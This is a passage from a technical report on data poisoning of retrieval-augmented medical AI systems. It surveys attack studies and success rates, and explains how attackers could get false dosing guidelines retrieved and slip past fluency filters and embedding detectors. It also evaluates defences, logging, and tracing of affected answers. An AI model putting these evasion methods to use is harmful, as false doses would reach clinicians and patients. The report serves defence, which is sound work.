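Some assistants work as agents, carrying out several steps on their own, such as searching a record and calculating a dose. An agent that saves earlier questions and answers and retrieves them to guide later work has a second document store. A false entry there could affect other patients, even if every medical record is accurate. Anyone who can ask the agent a question may be able to influence what it saves, so the rule that keeps unchecked answers out of the main store should also apply to this second store.

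### Which tests included a search

The highest failure rates are not all comparable, because in some studies the search had to retrieve the false document first, while in others the researchers put it directly into the prompt.

| Study | Where the false text was | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, *PoisonedRAG* | In the store, five texts per question | Retrieval and answers, on general questions | Attacker's answer in 91% to 99% of cases with PaLM 2 |
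| Xian and colleagues | In the store | Retrieval only | False document in the top two in 58% to 100% of cases |
| Yang and colleagues, M3Att | In the store, under 1% of entries | Retrieval and answers | Average loss of 8.78% |
| Zuo and colleagues, MedThreatRAG | In the store, 15% or 35% of entries | Answers after retrieval | LLaVA-Med on IU-Xray fell from 86.7% to 71.2% at the higher rate |
| Omar and colleagues, sham guidelines | In the prompt, beside the genuine text | Choice between two excerpts | Sham chosen in 40.6% of cases |
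| Zhang and colleagues, Med-Adv | In the prompt, alone | Answers | Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3% |

The last two rows show how a model may respond once it receives false text. To estimate the risk in a working system, a hospital would have to multiply such figures by the chance that its search returns the text. If that chance were 10%, a loss of 52 points would average about 5 points across all the affected questions. That average would obscure the wrong answer given to every clinician whose search returned the false passage.

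### How realistic the attacks are

The most common objection is that outsiders cannot write to a hospital's store. Xian and colleagues reply that medical researchers, including some at the US National Institutes of Health and the Mayo Clinic, have built RAG systems on PubMed, which is publicly accessible. This only partly answers the objection, because an attacker cannot add a page to PubMed as they could to Wikipedia and would first have to publish a paper. The article in *Cureus* that cited bixonimania shows that a false statement can get in this way, but the process is slow and leaves a record.

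Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison a store that draws on Wikipedia or the open web, and that an employee could poison a private store by adding files. They cite an estimate that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles. Their argument is convincing for a chatbot that searches the web, but weaker for a hospital that loads only named societies' guidelines. An attacker there would need inside help, a stolen login or control of a publisher's website. However, clinicians may also trust such a store more.

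Poisoned documents can change answers even when the attacker doesn't know exactly how clinicians will word their questions. Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions after they had prepared the poisoned documents, and the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time in most cases. They argue that medical questions follow standard patterns, which would help an attacker predict them. They also had GPT-4 write 100 questions that doctors might ask, and the attack succeeded for about 92% of them. But they ran the attack when they already had these questions, so the result does not show that an attacker could have predicted them.

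Yang and colleagues, who developed M3Att, are less optimistic about the attacker's chances. They argue that attackers usually cannot see future questions and that earlier attacks become much less effective without them. Both claims can be right, because rewording a known question is a much smaller change than asking an unexpected one. An attacker could make a good guess at common questions, such as the dose of a widely used drug in kidney failure, but a question that combines one patient's five diseases and twelve drugs is much harder to anticipate.

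With M3Att, an attacker doesn't need to know the questions but does need a sample of scans similar to those in the store. The researchers suggest that an attacker could collect this sample by querying the system and saving what it returns. That is plausible for a public service, but most outsiders couldn't query a system restricted to hospital staff. In the experiment, the sample came from the same collection as the store, so scans from another hospital might work less well.

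The amount of false evidence is another reason for caution. M3Att and Med-Adv gave the model one passage or report at a time, and *PoisonedRAG* filled nearly all of the five places for retrieved texts with false ones. A hospital's system might retrieve the false guideline together with the drug's official label and a local protocol. Zou and colleagues expect a text that is convincing alone to still influence the model when other texts are present. The sham-guideline test partly supports them, since models' answers often followed the false excerpt even when the genuine one was also provided. A fairer medical test would place one false document in a store with several genuine ones on the same subject, let the search choose which to retrieve, and have clinicians judge the answers.

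None of these medical tests took place in a working hospital system, and none estimates how often people attempt such attacks. The bixonimania experiment shows that false documents have changed the answers of public chatbots, but a researcher ran it to expose the problem. A lack of reported attacks on clinical stores would be only weak reassurance, because a wrong dose taken from a poisoned guideline looks like any other model error. A hospital can tell the two apart only if it records which chunks the model received for each answer.

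## Screening documents and limiting the harm of poisoned ones

Admission rules reduce how many people can add text to a store, but only checking the content can stop a false document that comes from an accepted source. If the document passes that check, the hospital can still limit how many of its passages reach the model, or change how the model uses them.

### Comparing a new guideline with its previous version

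Suppose version 4 of the invented kidney guideline tells doctors to avoid the anticoagulant in kidney failure. An attacker who controls the publisher's website posts a false version 5 that recommends 10 mg. The file comes from the right address and reads like a guideline, but it contradicts version 4 on a point that matters. Software can find the contradiction before the new version becomes searchable:

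1. It matches the sections of the two versions by heading and wording, because sections often move.
2. It lists every dose, unit, warning and contraindication that somebody added, removed or changed.
3. It discards differences in layout.
4. It shows the remaining differences to a reviewer, with both passages side by side and the publisher's own summary of changes.
5. It keeps the new version in quarantine until the reviewer decides.

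Comparison helps most with deletions, which are hard to notice by reading. In the sham-guideline test by Omar and colleagues, models failed to detect a missing drug warning more often than any other change. A comparison lists the missing warning as a change, so nobody has to remember that it should be there.

The time this check takes depends on how often guidelines change. If all 100 kidney-dosing documents are revised in a year, with ten important differences each, a reviewer who needs a minute per difference will take about 17 hours. At the same rate, 2,000 documents would take about 333 hours, so a hospital might limit the check to doses and contraindications.

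Version comparison has gaps. A new guideline has no previous version, and a complete rewrite may produce so many differences that the reviewer stops reading closely. An attacker can also hide a change. If version 3 recommended 10 mg and the real version 4 changed the dose, an attacker could replace version 4 with a copy that still recommends 10 mg, and the comparison would show no change in dose. Checking the publisher's summary of changes would help, unless the attacker has altered that too. The case for version comparison rests on reasoning rather than trial evidence.

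### Looking for unusual embeddings

Xian and colleagues developed a detector for false documents that include the expected question, an attack they had tested on medical stores. Such a document lies much closer to the question than genuine passages do, so its embedding differs from theirs in an unusual direction.

The hospital first needs a set of documents that it knows to be clean and that relate to the questions it wants to protect. The software calculates the average of their embeddings, *μ*, and a matrix, *Σ*, that records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. It then gives each new document, with embedding *x*, the score

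$$s(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

This is a squared distance from the average, adjusted for the normal variation in each direction. For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, the average is (0, 0), and clean documents have a variance of 16 in the first number and 1 in the second. Documents at (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally far from the average, but the first scores 16 ÷ 16 = 1, which is normal, while the second scores 16 ÷ 1 = 16, which is unusual.

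Real embeddings have so many dimensions that *Σ* is hard to estimate from a limited set of documents. The researchers stabilise the estimate by mixing in a small amount of equal variation in every direction. Too much mixing hides the pattern the detector needs. Detection fell from 99% with the least mixing to 95–98% with the most.

The software flags any document that scores higher than 95% of the clean set. In the medical tests, this caught over 98% of the poisoned documents. It also caught more than 95% of the false texts from *PoisonedRAG*. A simpler check on the length of the embedding caught fewer than half with two of the three search models, but worked well with the third, probably because that model gives longer documents longer embeddings.

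The threshold also determines how much review work the detector creates. If new documents resemble the clean set, the detector will flag about 5% of them by mistake. In a store of 10,000 documents, that means about 500 false alarms, or about 42 hours of review at five minutes each. If ten documents were poisoned and the detector caught all ten, only about one flagged document in 50 would be poisoned.

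The detector looks for signs of how the attacker got the document retrieved, not for false medical claims. A genuine guideline with one altered dose will have almost the same embedding as the original, so it would probably pass. A false passage written as ordinary prose, without the question in it, might also pass, and such passages often changed answers in *PoisonedRAG*.

### Fluency filters

Some attacks use software to adjust a text until it ranks highly, which can leave strings of words that no person would write. A fluency filter looks for them by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. If the model gives the *i*-th of *N* tokens a probability of *pᵢ*, then

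$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter rejects texts whose perplexity is above a chosen limit.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences, including this filter, on general questions. The filter made almost no difference on Natural Questions, where an attack based on *PoisonedRAG* succeeded 62% of the time without it and 60% with it. On HotpotQA, the filter cut the success rate of one attack that uses optimised text from 30% to 1%, and of another from 100% to 57%, but it did nothing against most of the others.

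A perplexity filter lets well-written falsehoods through because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, not whether the claim is true. "Give 10 mg in kidney failure" is as fluent as "avoid in kidney failure". The researchers also found it hard to choose a perplexity limit for a store with many kinds of text. Clinical records would make this harder, because a doctor's abbreviated note may look less natural than a polished false guideline. The filter takes little compute, but it is likely to catch only crude attacks.

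### Checking claims against a drug database

Software can check the claims in a new document against a drug database. It extracts each statement, such as "this anticoagulant, kidney failure, 10 mg", and looks up the same drug and condition. Some databases are knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between items, such as an "unsafe in" link between a drug and a disease. If the document contradicts the database, the document goes to a pharmacist.

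The lookup should use the database itself, because a language model may not know enough to replace it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison on real patients' medication lists. Conventional drug-checking software identified 280 clinically relevant interactions, and GPT-4 identified 80. For one type of heart-rhythm risk, the software identified 85 and GPT-4 identified 8, or 19 when the researchers asked about that risk specifically. Newer models may do better.

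A model may still have to extract the statements, and it can misread them. Artsi and colleagues note that "OD" means "once daily" in Britain but "right eye" in North America, and that countries report HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, in different units. Such misreadings would produce false alarms or hide a real conflict.

The software also has to start from the database's list of contraindications for the drug and check that the document mentions each one, because a guideline that omits a contraindication contains no false statement to look up. This check will flag many sound documents, since few guidelines repeat every warning, so it is best kept for dosing documents.

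A genuine new guideline may conflict with an outdated database, so a conflict should prompt a review rather than automatic rejection. A false document may also contain nothing that a database could contradict. In M3Att, the attack on stores of scans, Yang and colleagues changed "massive" to "moderate" in a report, or an immediate CT scan to a follow-up in six months. Either altered version could be right for some patient, so only a comparison with the scan or the original report would reveal the change.

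### Limiting one document's influence on the search

If a false document gets into the store, its chunks may fill all five places in the top-k. A developer can limit each source to one or two places, which leaves room for passages that disagree. The limit should apply to the publisher or author as well as the file, because an attacker could otherwise split a false guideline into five files.

This limit can also remove necessary text. The genuine kidney guideline may have its dose table in one chunk, the exception in a second and the monitoring advice in a third. With a limit of two, the model might never receive the exception. Counting a whole section as one item and passing it on intact is safer. A limit also does not stop an attack that needs only one false passage.

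Freeing places in the retrieved results helps only if the store has sound documents to fill them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding texts that supported the right answer. On the Natural Questions dataset, the success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* attack fell from 62% to 11% with five extra texts per question, and to 3% with thirty. The success rate of an attack that makes each false text persuasive by itself fell from 88% to 50%, and then to 20%. A hospital would probably see smaller gains, because the researchers began each added text with the question, which helped it rank highly. Still, the results suggest that a complete store, with several independent sources on each dangerous subject, helps defend against poisoning.

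Retrieving more passages does not have the same effect. On the original Natural Questions store, most attacks stayed effective no matter how many passages the system retrieved, because few of the extra passages contained the right answer.

The similarity measure also affects whether poisoning attacks succeed. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, but some systems use the dot product, which gives longer embeddings higher scores. On the Natural Questions dataset, one attack designed to make the system refuse questions worked 97% of the time with the dot product and never with cosine similarity. Using cosine similarity has little downside if the embedding model works well with it.

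### Varying the order of the passages

Shuffling the passages removes the advantage a false document gains from appearing first, but it does not help the model identify that document as false. With a random order, models in the sham-guideline test would still have been right only about 60% of the time.

Asking the model twice, with the order of the excerpts reversed, is more useful. If the two answers differ, the system can show both sources and let the clinician decide. The error would pass unnoticed only if the model chose the sham in both orders. In the test, it chose the sham in 17.7% of cases when the genuine excerpt came first, so as a rough estimate the error would pass unnoticed in at most 17.7% of cases, compared with about 40% for a model that answers once. Asking twice requires a second model call for every question and, whenever a false guideline is present, produces many disagreements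 for people to settle. With five passages there are 120 possible orders, so two runs would also test the effect of order less thoroughly.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG prevents one passage from influencing how the model reads the others. The model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, without seeing the rest. Software then ranks the keywords in those answers, and the model writes a final answer from the highest-ranked ones. With five passages, this takes at least five model calls.

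A simplified, hypothetical vote shows the strength and weakness of this approach. Suppose the system retrieves five passages about the anticoagulant in kidney failure, and one is poisoned.

| Passages retrieved | Votes for "avoid" | Votes for "10 mg" | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound, one poisoned | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One sound, three irrelevant, one poisoned | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Four irrelevant, one poisoned | 0 | 1 | 4 |

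Every row has the same single poisoned passage, and only the number of sound documents changes. In a complete store, the poisoned passage is outvoted 4 to 1. If a partial ingest leaves out three of the sound documents, the search returns irrelevant passages in their place, which count as abstentions, and the vote is tied 1 to 1. If the fourth sound document is also missing, the poisoned passage has the only vote and determines the answer.

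Even a complete store may produce the result in the second row. In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, only about one in five retrieved passages was relevant, and the model may still draw an answer from an irrelevant passage instead of abstaining. The general guideline on the drug could yield the ordinary 20 mg, and the answers from three genuine passages like it would outnumber those from the sound guideline and the poisoned one.

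A developer could require at least two votes from independent publishers and have the system abstain otherwise. That would settle the tie safely, but it would block answers from a hospital protocol that exists in only one document. Answering from each passage separately also makes it harder to combine facts, for example when one passage gives a dose and another gives an exception to it.

On Natural Questions, the seven attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer succeeded 51% to 97% of the time without a defense and 23% to 31% of the time with RobustRAG. RobustRAG also caused some needless refusals. One attack had no effect on the undefended system, which answered 99% of the questions correctly. Under the same attack, the system with RobustRAG answered 84% correctly and replied "I don't know" to 14%, perhaps because too many individual passages lacked the answer.

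### How seven defences compare

The full benchmark by Zhang and colleagues has 15 question sets, made up of five existing sets and two expanded versions of each. Seven attacks are meant to produce a particular wrong answer. The other six are meant to make the system refuse to answer, three of them only when a question contains a certain word. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini with five retrieved texts and 100 questions per attack.

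Three of the seven defences are new here. InstructRAG instructs the model to explain how the passages support its answer, and to rely on its own knowledge if they are unhelpful or harmful. Astute RAG has the model write down its own knowledge, merge this with the passages and answer from the result. TrustRAG groups the retrieved texts by similarity, discards the suspicious ones and lets the model combine the rest with its own knowledge.

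The table gives results for three attacks on Natural Questions. Each cell shows the attack's success rate, followed by the share of correct answers.

| Defence | False passages from *PoisonedRAG* | Text written to persuade by itself | Text that causes refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62%, 27% | 88%, 4% | 87%, 13% |
| Rewording the question | 62%, 25% | 83%, 4% | 97%, 2% |
| Fluency filter | 60%, 27% | 89%, 4% | 88%, 12% |
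| Embedding length | 61%, 27% | 89%, 4% | 87%, 12% |
| InstructRAG | 57%, 39% | 62%, 37% | 0%, 78% |
| Astute RAG | 58%, 39% | 69%, 23% | 1%, 73% |
| RobustRAG | 31%, 43% | 26%, 46% | 11%, 78% |
| TrustRAG | 5%, 68% | 4%, 70% | 1%, 74% |

The fluency filter and the embedding-length check barely changed any result in this table. InstructRAG and Astute RAG almost eliminated the refusals but were much less effective against a specific false answer. A false answer is more dangerous for a clinician than a refusal because it is harder to notice.

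TrustRAG looks best, but it lost much of the benefit of retrieval. Without any attack, the ordinary system answered 82% of the first two groups of questions correctly and 99% of the third. In many of the other tests, TrustRAG was more than 20 percentage points less accurate than that. According to its logs, it often discarded all five texts, even when all of them were sound. A hospital using TrustRAG might believe that the answers came from its guidelines when they came from the model's memory.

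The choice of model also matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted the attacks much better than the other models in the benchmark, although none was immune. All the models are now old, and none of the question sets was medical.

### Choosing among five answers with Med-TrustRouter

Med-TrustRouter is a medical defence from the team that built the Med-Adv benchmark of poisoned passages. It does not apply one rule to every question. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the comparison of seven defences) designed it to choose, for each question, how far to trust the outside text:

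1. The system produces five candidate answers. The first is the model's direct answer, without outside text. The second uses the retrieved passage. The third reviews a chain of reasoning supplied with the question. For the fourth, a different model checks the direct answer. For the fifth, the model writes down what it remembers and reconciles that with the passage.
2. A separate judge model rates the passage for trustworthiness, relevance, sufficiency and signs of poisoning.
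3. Software combines the ratings with other signals, such as which candidates agree, to make 53 measurements in all.
4. For each candidate, 30 small statistical models estimate the chance that it is correct. Their average is the estimate, and the spread among them shows its uncertainty.
5. The software calculates each candidate's estimated gain over the direct answer and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.
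6. It keeps the direct answer unless another candidate is confidently better. There is one exception: if the judge marks the passage as trustworthy, the software chooses between the second and third candidates without this test.

If *μₐ* is the estimated chance that candidate *a* is correct, *μ₀* is the same estimate for the direct answer and *σₐ* is the uncertainty, the score is

$$s_a=(\mu_a-\mu_0)-0.25\,\sigma_a$$

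A candidate replaces the direct answer only if it scores at least 0.02 higher, its own score is at least −0.05, and its uncertainty is no more than 0.30. Suppose the direct answer has an estimated chance of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.04, so its score is −0.01. A reconciled answer with a chance of 0.78 and an uncertainty of 0.08 scores 0.06 and replaces it. If its chance were only 0.72, it would score 0.00, and the system would keep the direct answer because a lead of 0.01 is too small.

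The researchers tested the system on seven sets of questions. Three contained ordinary medical exam or research questions, two included poisoned passages, and two included poisoned chains of reasoning. Over five training runs, Med-TrustRouter averaged 78.9% across the seven sets and 69.2% on its worst one. Its scores on individual sets come from a single run, in which its lowest was 68.2%. The table shows accuracy on the sets most relevant to a document store. FaithfulRAG, another competitor, compares the model's knowledge with the passage fact by fact to find conflicts.

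| Method | Poisoned passages | Poisoned passages, harder questions | Useful passages (PubMedQA) | Average of seven sets | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 86.4% | 72.9% | 48.1% | 75.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 54.7% | 34.1% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 21.7% |
| InstructRAG | 91.1% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 78.0% | 54.6% |
| Astute RAG | 91.1% | 64.7% | 54.8% | 76.3% | 54.8% |
| FaithfulRAG | 86.6% | 62.4% | 63.1% | 75.6% | 56.7% |
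| RobustRAG | 80.9% | 54.1% | 49.8% | 65.5% | 40.2% |
| Med-TrustRouter | 88.1% | 68.2% | 70.5% | 78.9% | 69.2% |

RobustRAG's scores say little about its vote, because each question came with only one outside text.

InstructRAG compares much better with Med-TrustRouter for a document store than in the worst case, where it was far behind, because its drop to 54.6% came on a set with poisoned reasoning, not poisoned documents. On all five sets without poisoned reasoning, it scored higher than Med-TrustRouter, and it needed one model call per question instead of an average of 5.81. A hospital that worries only about false documents would therefore have good reason to try InstructRAG first.

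InstructRAG did much worse in the general benchmark than in the medical test, with the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeding 57% of the time. The medical test used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model that could already answer most of the exam questions, and gave it one false passage at a time. Each of these differences would help a method that falls back on the model's own knowledge.

The rule that protects the direct answer can also fail. On the harder questions with poisoned passages, Med-TrustRouter replaced 8 of 62 correct direct answers with wrong ones and corrected only 4 of 23 wrong ones, so it would have done better by ignoring the passages. The set has only 85 test questions, so the exact difference is uncertain.

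The system relies heavily on the judge. Without its ratings, the worst-case score in the single run fell from 68.2% to 56.0%. The judge identified over 92% of the poisoned passages in the data used to build the system. The researchers argue that if it fails on a new kind of attack, the system will fall back towards the direct answer. This holds when the judge is uncertain, but if an attack causes it to rate a false passage as trustworthy, the exception in step 6 skips the test that protects the direct answer.

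The researchers estimate that the system costs about $6.94 per 1,000 questions, which is little for a hospital, but its five or six model calls may delay an answer. It also needs training questions with known answers. When the researchers hid the multiple-choice options, the system still averaged 80.6%, compared with 78.8% for the direct answer, on the 282 questions they could score.

### Resisting false evidence and using true evidence

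A system that ignored every document would be immune to poisoned ones but would gain nothing from retrieval. On PubMedQA, ordinary retrieval raised the model's score by 21.6 points, while Astute RAG raised it by only 6.7. Yet Astute RAG was one of the two best methods on the main set of poisoned passages, where it scored 36 points higher than ordinary retrieval.

Which method is better on average depends on how often the evidence is poisoned. If a share *r* of questions has evidence like the poisoned set and the rest has evidence like PubMedQA, Astute RAG comes out ahead when

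$$36.4\,r>14.9\,(1-r)$$

or when *r* is above about 29%. Few hospitals would expect so much poison. The calculation treats all errors as equal, however, and a false dose can do far more harm than a missed research finding. It also mixes two different sets of questions. InstructRAG did well on both, so a developer does not always have to give up one kind of accuracy for the other.

Defences that check documents against what the model learned in training have a further problem in medicine, because they can mistake a genuine update for a falsehood. Suppose the model learned version 3 of the kidney guideline in training and then receives version 4. The new advice contradicts the old, just as a poisoned document would, and the defence may favour the old dose. A forged letter in a patient's record can't be checked this way, because the model learned nothing about that patient in training. In both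 cases, the document's provenance is better evidence than the model's assessment of its content.

### Restricting what a poisoned document can reach

Some harm comes from what the system does after reading a document, such as revealing another patient's record. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested whether a safer design could limit such harm in an application that writes medical reports, including reports on Covid-19. The original design gave one AI agent every tool. The new one divided the work among several agents and gave each only the data and tools it needed.

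Across five models, the redesign cut the success rate of poisoned entries in the document store from 31% to 10%. These entries contained instructions to the model, so the test was more about prompt injection than false medical facts. The success rate fell from 42% to 25% for instructions hidden in patients' data fields, and from 21.7% to 2.5% for attacks with aims outside the report, such as disclosing data or misusing a tool. No patient's record leaked. The accuracy of the reports also rose, from 72.5% to 86.5%.

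The 35 attacks that still succeeded were the clinically important ones, and 32 of them changed the Covid-19 diagnosis. Restricting tools cannot prevent this, because the agent must be able to write a diagnosis. Kearns concludes that something other than the language model has to verify clinical output. For a dosing system, ordinary software could check the dose in each answer against a drug database and the patient's latest kidney result, and withhold the answer if they conflict. That check would work whether the wrong dose came from an attacker, a parsing error or the model.

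### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers can also learn from a published defence what to avoid. The tests of the embedding detector, the seven compared defences and Med-TrustRouter did not include an attacker who had studied the defence and changed the attack to defeat it. The "adaptive attacks" in the comparison of seven defences were adapted by the researchers to systems with images or agents, rather than to the defences. All the reported detection rates could therefore be lower in practice.

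An attacker can keep the false dose and still pass a fluency filter by writing well, and may pass the embedding detector by leaving out the question and imitating a real guideline. Version comparison and database checks are harder to evade because they test the dose itself, so the attacker has to find a drug or a claim that they do not cover. For dosing documents, a hospital should spend its reviewers' time on those two checks first.

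It can also test its defences directly. A pharmacist and a developer who know all the checks could write 20 false guidelines and submit them to a copy of the store that clinicians cannot reach. Any that get through will show where the checks are weak. If the checks stop all 20, the result is encouraging but limited, because a defence that misses 14% of such documents would still have about a 5% chance of doing so.

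## Correcting the store and tracing affected answers

No set of checks catches every fault, so a hospital needs a plan for handling faults found in a store that clinicians already use. Correcting the store may take only hours. Finding the wrong answers that clinicians have already received takes longer and depends on what the software recorded when it gave them.

Suppose the invented hospital has two such faults. It put its store into service on 1 April without the 100 kidney-dosing documents. A pharmacist noticed on 20 April, and the hospital then loaded them. The second fault began on 4 May, when the hospital loaded the false version 5 of the anticoagulant guideline, which recommends 10 mg in kidney failure. A kidney specialist reported it on 18 May.

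### The order of repairs

1. Staff stop the system from using the faulty text. They move every chunk of the false guideline to quarantine, which also preserves it as evidence. A missing document leaves nothing to withdraw, so in April they set the system to decline questions about kidney dosing and name the missing source.
2. They warn clinicians, giving the drug, the wrong advice and the dates, because someone may be about to act on an earlier answer.
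3. They copy the logs and the current index before anyone changes them.
4. They establish when the document entered or vanished by looking up its identifier in the saved index versions. With 30 nightly versions, they can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes at most five checks.
5. They switch searches to the last sound version, then reapply every withdrawal and safety warning issued since.
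6. They remove copies of the faulty text from caches, summaries and agents' memories.
7. They rerun the completeness and known-answer tests, and add a test for the fault they have just found. After the May incident, a question about kidney failure should retrieve version 4 and never version 5.

The index from the night of 3 May was sound. In April there was no sound version to return to, because the store had lacked the kidney documents from its first day. The hospital had to load them and build a new index.

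The date in the provenance record should match the date found in the index versions. If it doesn't, someone may have altered the record or written to the index directly, and the hospital should suspect that more than one document is affected. In either case, staff should review everything that arrived by the same route and close that route until they know how the false guideline got through.

### Copies outside the index

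Removing the false guideline from the index does not remove text that the system has already derived from it. Many systems cache answers to common questions to reply faster, and a cached "10 mg" would remain after the guideline was removed. The simplest remedy is to clear the whole cache. If the software labels each cached answer with the index version that produced it, the system automatically stops using the old answers when it switches to another index.

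An agent's memory is harder to clean, because the agent may have saved the false dose in its own words. Each saved entry should include the identifiers of the chunks it was based on. Without them, staff have to search by drug name and date, or delete everything the agent saved after 4 May. Staff should clean the memory before clinicians use the agent again, or it may retrieve the false dose and save it again.

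If a signed summary in a patient's record is wrong, a clinician should add a dated correction rather than delete the summary, because deletion would hide what other staff relied on. The retrieval system should return the correction along with the original. If the summary has gone to another hospital or to the patient, someone has to contact the recipient.

Staff should also mark the index versions and backups from 4 to 18 May as unsafe to restore. They should check the test questions too, because the corrected store will fail any that a pharmacist wrote from version 5.

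### What the log must contain

Tracing an affected answer requires a record of the passages the system retrieved, as well as the documents they came from. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a retrieval system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that gave different answers to two nearly identical questions. The search had returned different passages from the same document, a treatment protocol for the first question and only a definition for the second, so a log of document titles would not have explained why the answers differed.

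| Logged item | Use after a fault |
|---|---|
| Event identifier and time | Shows whether the answer falls in the affected period |
| User and patient | Shows whom to contact and whose treatment to check |
| Question, full prompt and search filter | Lets staff run the question again |
| Identifiers of the retrieved chunks, with ranks and scores | Finds answers for which the search returned a false document |
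| Chunks that the software put in the prompt | Excludes passages that the model never received |
| Document version and retraction status at the time | Separates version 4 from version 5 |
| Versions of the parser and the embedding model | Finds answers affected by a faulty conversion |
| Index version | Finds answers given while a document was missing |
| Model, version and settings | Allows a fair repeat |
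| Answer and citations | Shows what the clinician read |

Existing tools and proposals cover most of this list. *ragR* (2026) describes a package that saves the question, final prompt, answer, retrieved chunks with their identifiers, model names and time. A hospital would need to add the document and index versions. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record for every use of a medical model. The record includes the user, the patient and the databases searched. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends recording a document's version separately from the version of the software that extracted its text, because either can change without the other.

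*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that commercial services such as Amazon Bedrock return the source of each retrieved passage, but that none of the four vendors it examined provides cryptographic proof that the document store is unaltered. The model generates the citations, so they cannot replace a list of retrieved chunks. Vendors of proprietary models also may not disclose exactly which version produced an answer. Patil and colleagues suggest that researchers facing this problem keep transcripts or a frozen set of sample outputs, and a hospital could do the same.

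The log need not be large. At 1,000 questions a day and 20 kilobytes per entry, a year of entries takes up about 7 gigabytes. Systems that load whole patient records would need far more space, so MedLog stores identifiers that staff can use to retrieve large inputs later. This works only if the hospital also keeps the old versions of those inputs.

### Tracing a false document

The false guideline has an identifier, so staff can search the log for every answer whose prompt contained one of its chunks. Suppose the system answered 14,000 questions between 4 and 18 May, and 60 of the prompts contained text from version 5. A pharmacist can read those 60 answers in about five hours and pick out the ones that recommended the drug in kidney failure. The search should also cover answers that came from a cache or an agent's memory. These may have no retrieved chunks of their own, so the log has to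 link them to the original answer.

The presence of a chunk in the prompt does not prove that it caused the error. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) tests this by replaying the logged prompt with one chunk hidden at a time and checking whether the wrong answer goes away. It then hides single sentences within the most suspicious chunk, and finally narrows the sentence to a short phrase. In the paper's example, a system wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, and the replay traces the error to one false sentence in the third of three passages.

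To limit the work, the software tests at most five chunks, five sentences and twelve phrases in each round. The same method could locate a misread dose in a genuine guideline, so that staff could correct one line instead of withdrawing the document. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so staff should repeat each replay before drawing a conclusion.

An attacker may have planted other false texts that the search did not return. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that looks for them. It retrieves the top *k* texts for the affected question, has a language model judge whether each one encourages the wrong answer, removes those that do, and retrieves again until *k* texts have passed. It classified at least 97.4% of texts correctly in tests of three attacks on three general question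 sets.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, found that four attacks designed to make a system refuse questions still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after RAGForensics had removed the texts it identified. Their system, RAGOrigin, searches further down the ranking. It takes the texts in groups of *k*, asks the model to answer from each group alone, and stops when only half of the groups have led to the wrong answer. With *k* = 5 and a wrong answer of "10 mg", it examines ten texts if the model gives that answer from the first group but not the second, and twenty if the model gives it from the first two groups but not the next two.

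RAGOrigin then scores each text on how similar it is to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording and how strongly it leads a model to the wrong answer. It splits the texts into two clusters by their average score and labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned. Removing those texts cut the success rate of all nine attacks to 1% or less on five general question sets. But the method always produces two clusters, so it would label some texts as poisoned even if none were. Staff should quarantine the flagged texts and have a pharmacist check them, because deleting a genuine guideline would create a new gap in the store.

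Both systems could mislead a hospital whose real problem is a missing document. In April, the general guideline led the model to recommend 20 mg for patients in kidney failure. RAGForensics instructs its judge to consider only whether a text encourages the reported answer, not whether the text is correct. The general guideline is genuine but encourages the 20 mg answer, so the judge would probably label the guideline as poisoned. Comparing the store with its manifest first would avoid this mistake.

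### Tracing a missing document

The April log contains no trace of the missing guidelines, because the search never returned them. Staff cannot look up an absence by its identifier. They have to run the old questions again on the repaired store and see which ones would have received different evidence:

1. They use the index versions to fix the period, here 1 to 20 April, and extract every question from it, perhaps 20,000.
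2. They repeat only the searches. At 100 embeddings per second, embedding the questions takes less than four minutes.
3. They select the questions for which a restored kidney document now appears in the top-k, perhaps 300.
4. They generate new answers to those questions from both the old and the repaired index, using the same model. Running both shows whether a change comes from the restored document or from the model's normal variation.
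5. A pharmacist compares the new answers with what clinicians received, and follows up any difference in a dose or warning.

This will miss questions that named the drug but not the patient's kidney disease, because even the repaired store may return the general guideline for them. The hospital can find these cases without the log, since its prescribing system should be able to list every patient with poor kidney function who received one of the affected drugs from 1 April onwards. A pharmacist can then check those prescriptions, including any that followed an unlogged conversation.

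Staff can use a similar shortcut when patient records are missing. At Saint-Luc, where the assistant lacked pathology results, they could have listed every summary written for a patient who already had a pathology report at the time. Rerunning the summaries on today's records would be less reliable, because those records now include results that arrived after the original summaries were written.

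Staff have to search for answers affected by a damaged document in two ways. If the parser changed 2.5 mg to 25 mg, they can use the log to find who received the altered chunk. If it dropped the paragraph on kidney failure, they have to repeat the old questions, because the lost text has no identifier to search for.

### Whether clinicians would catch the error

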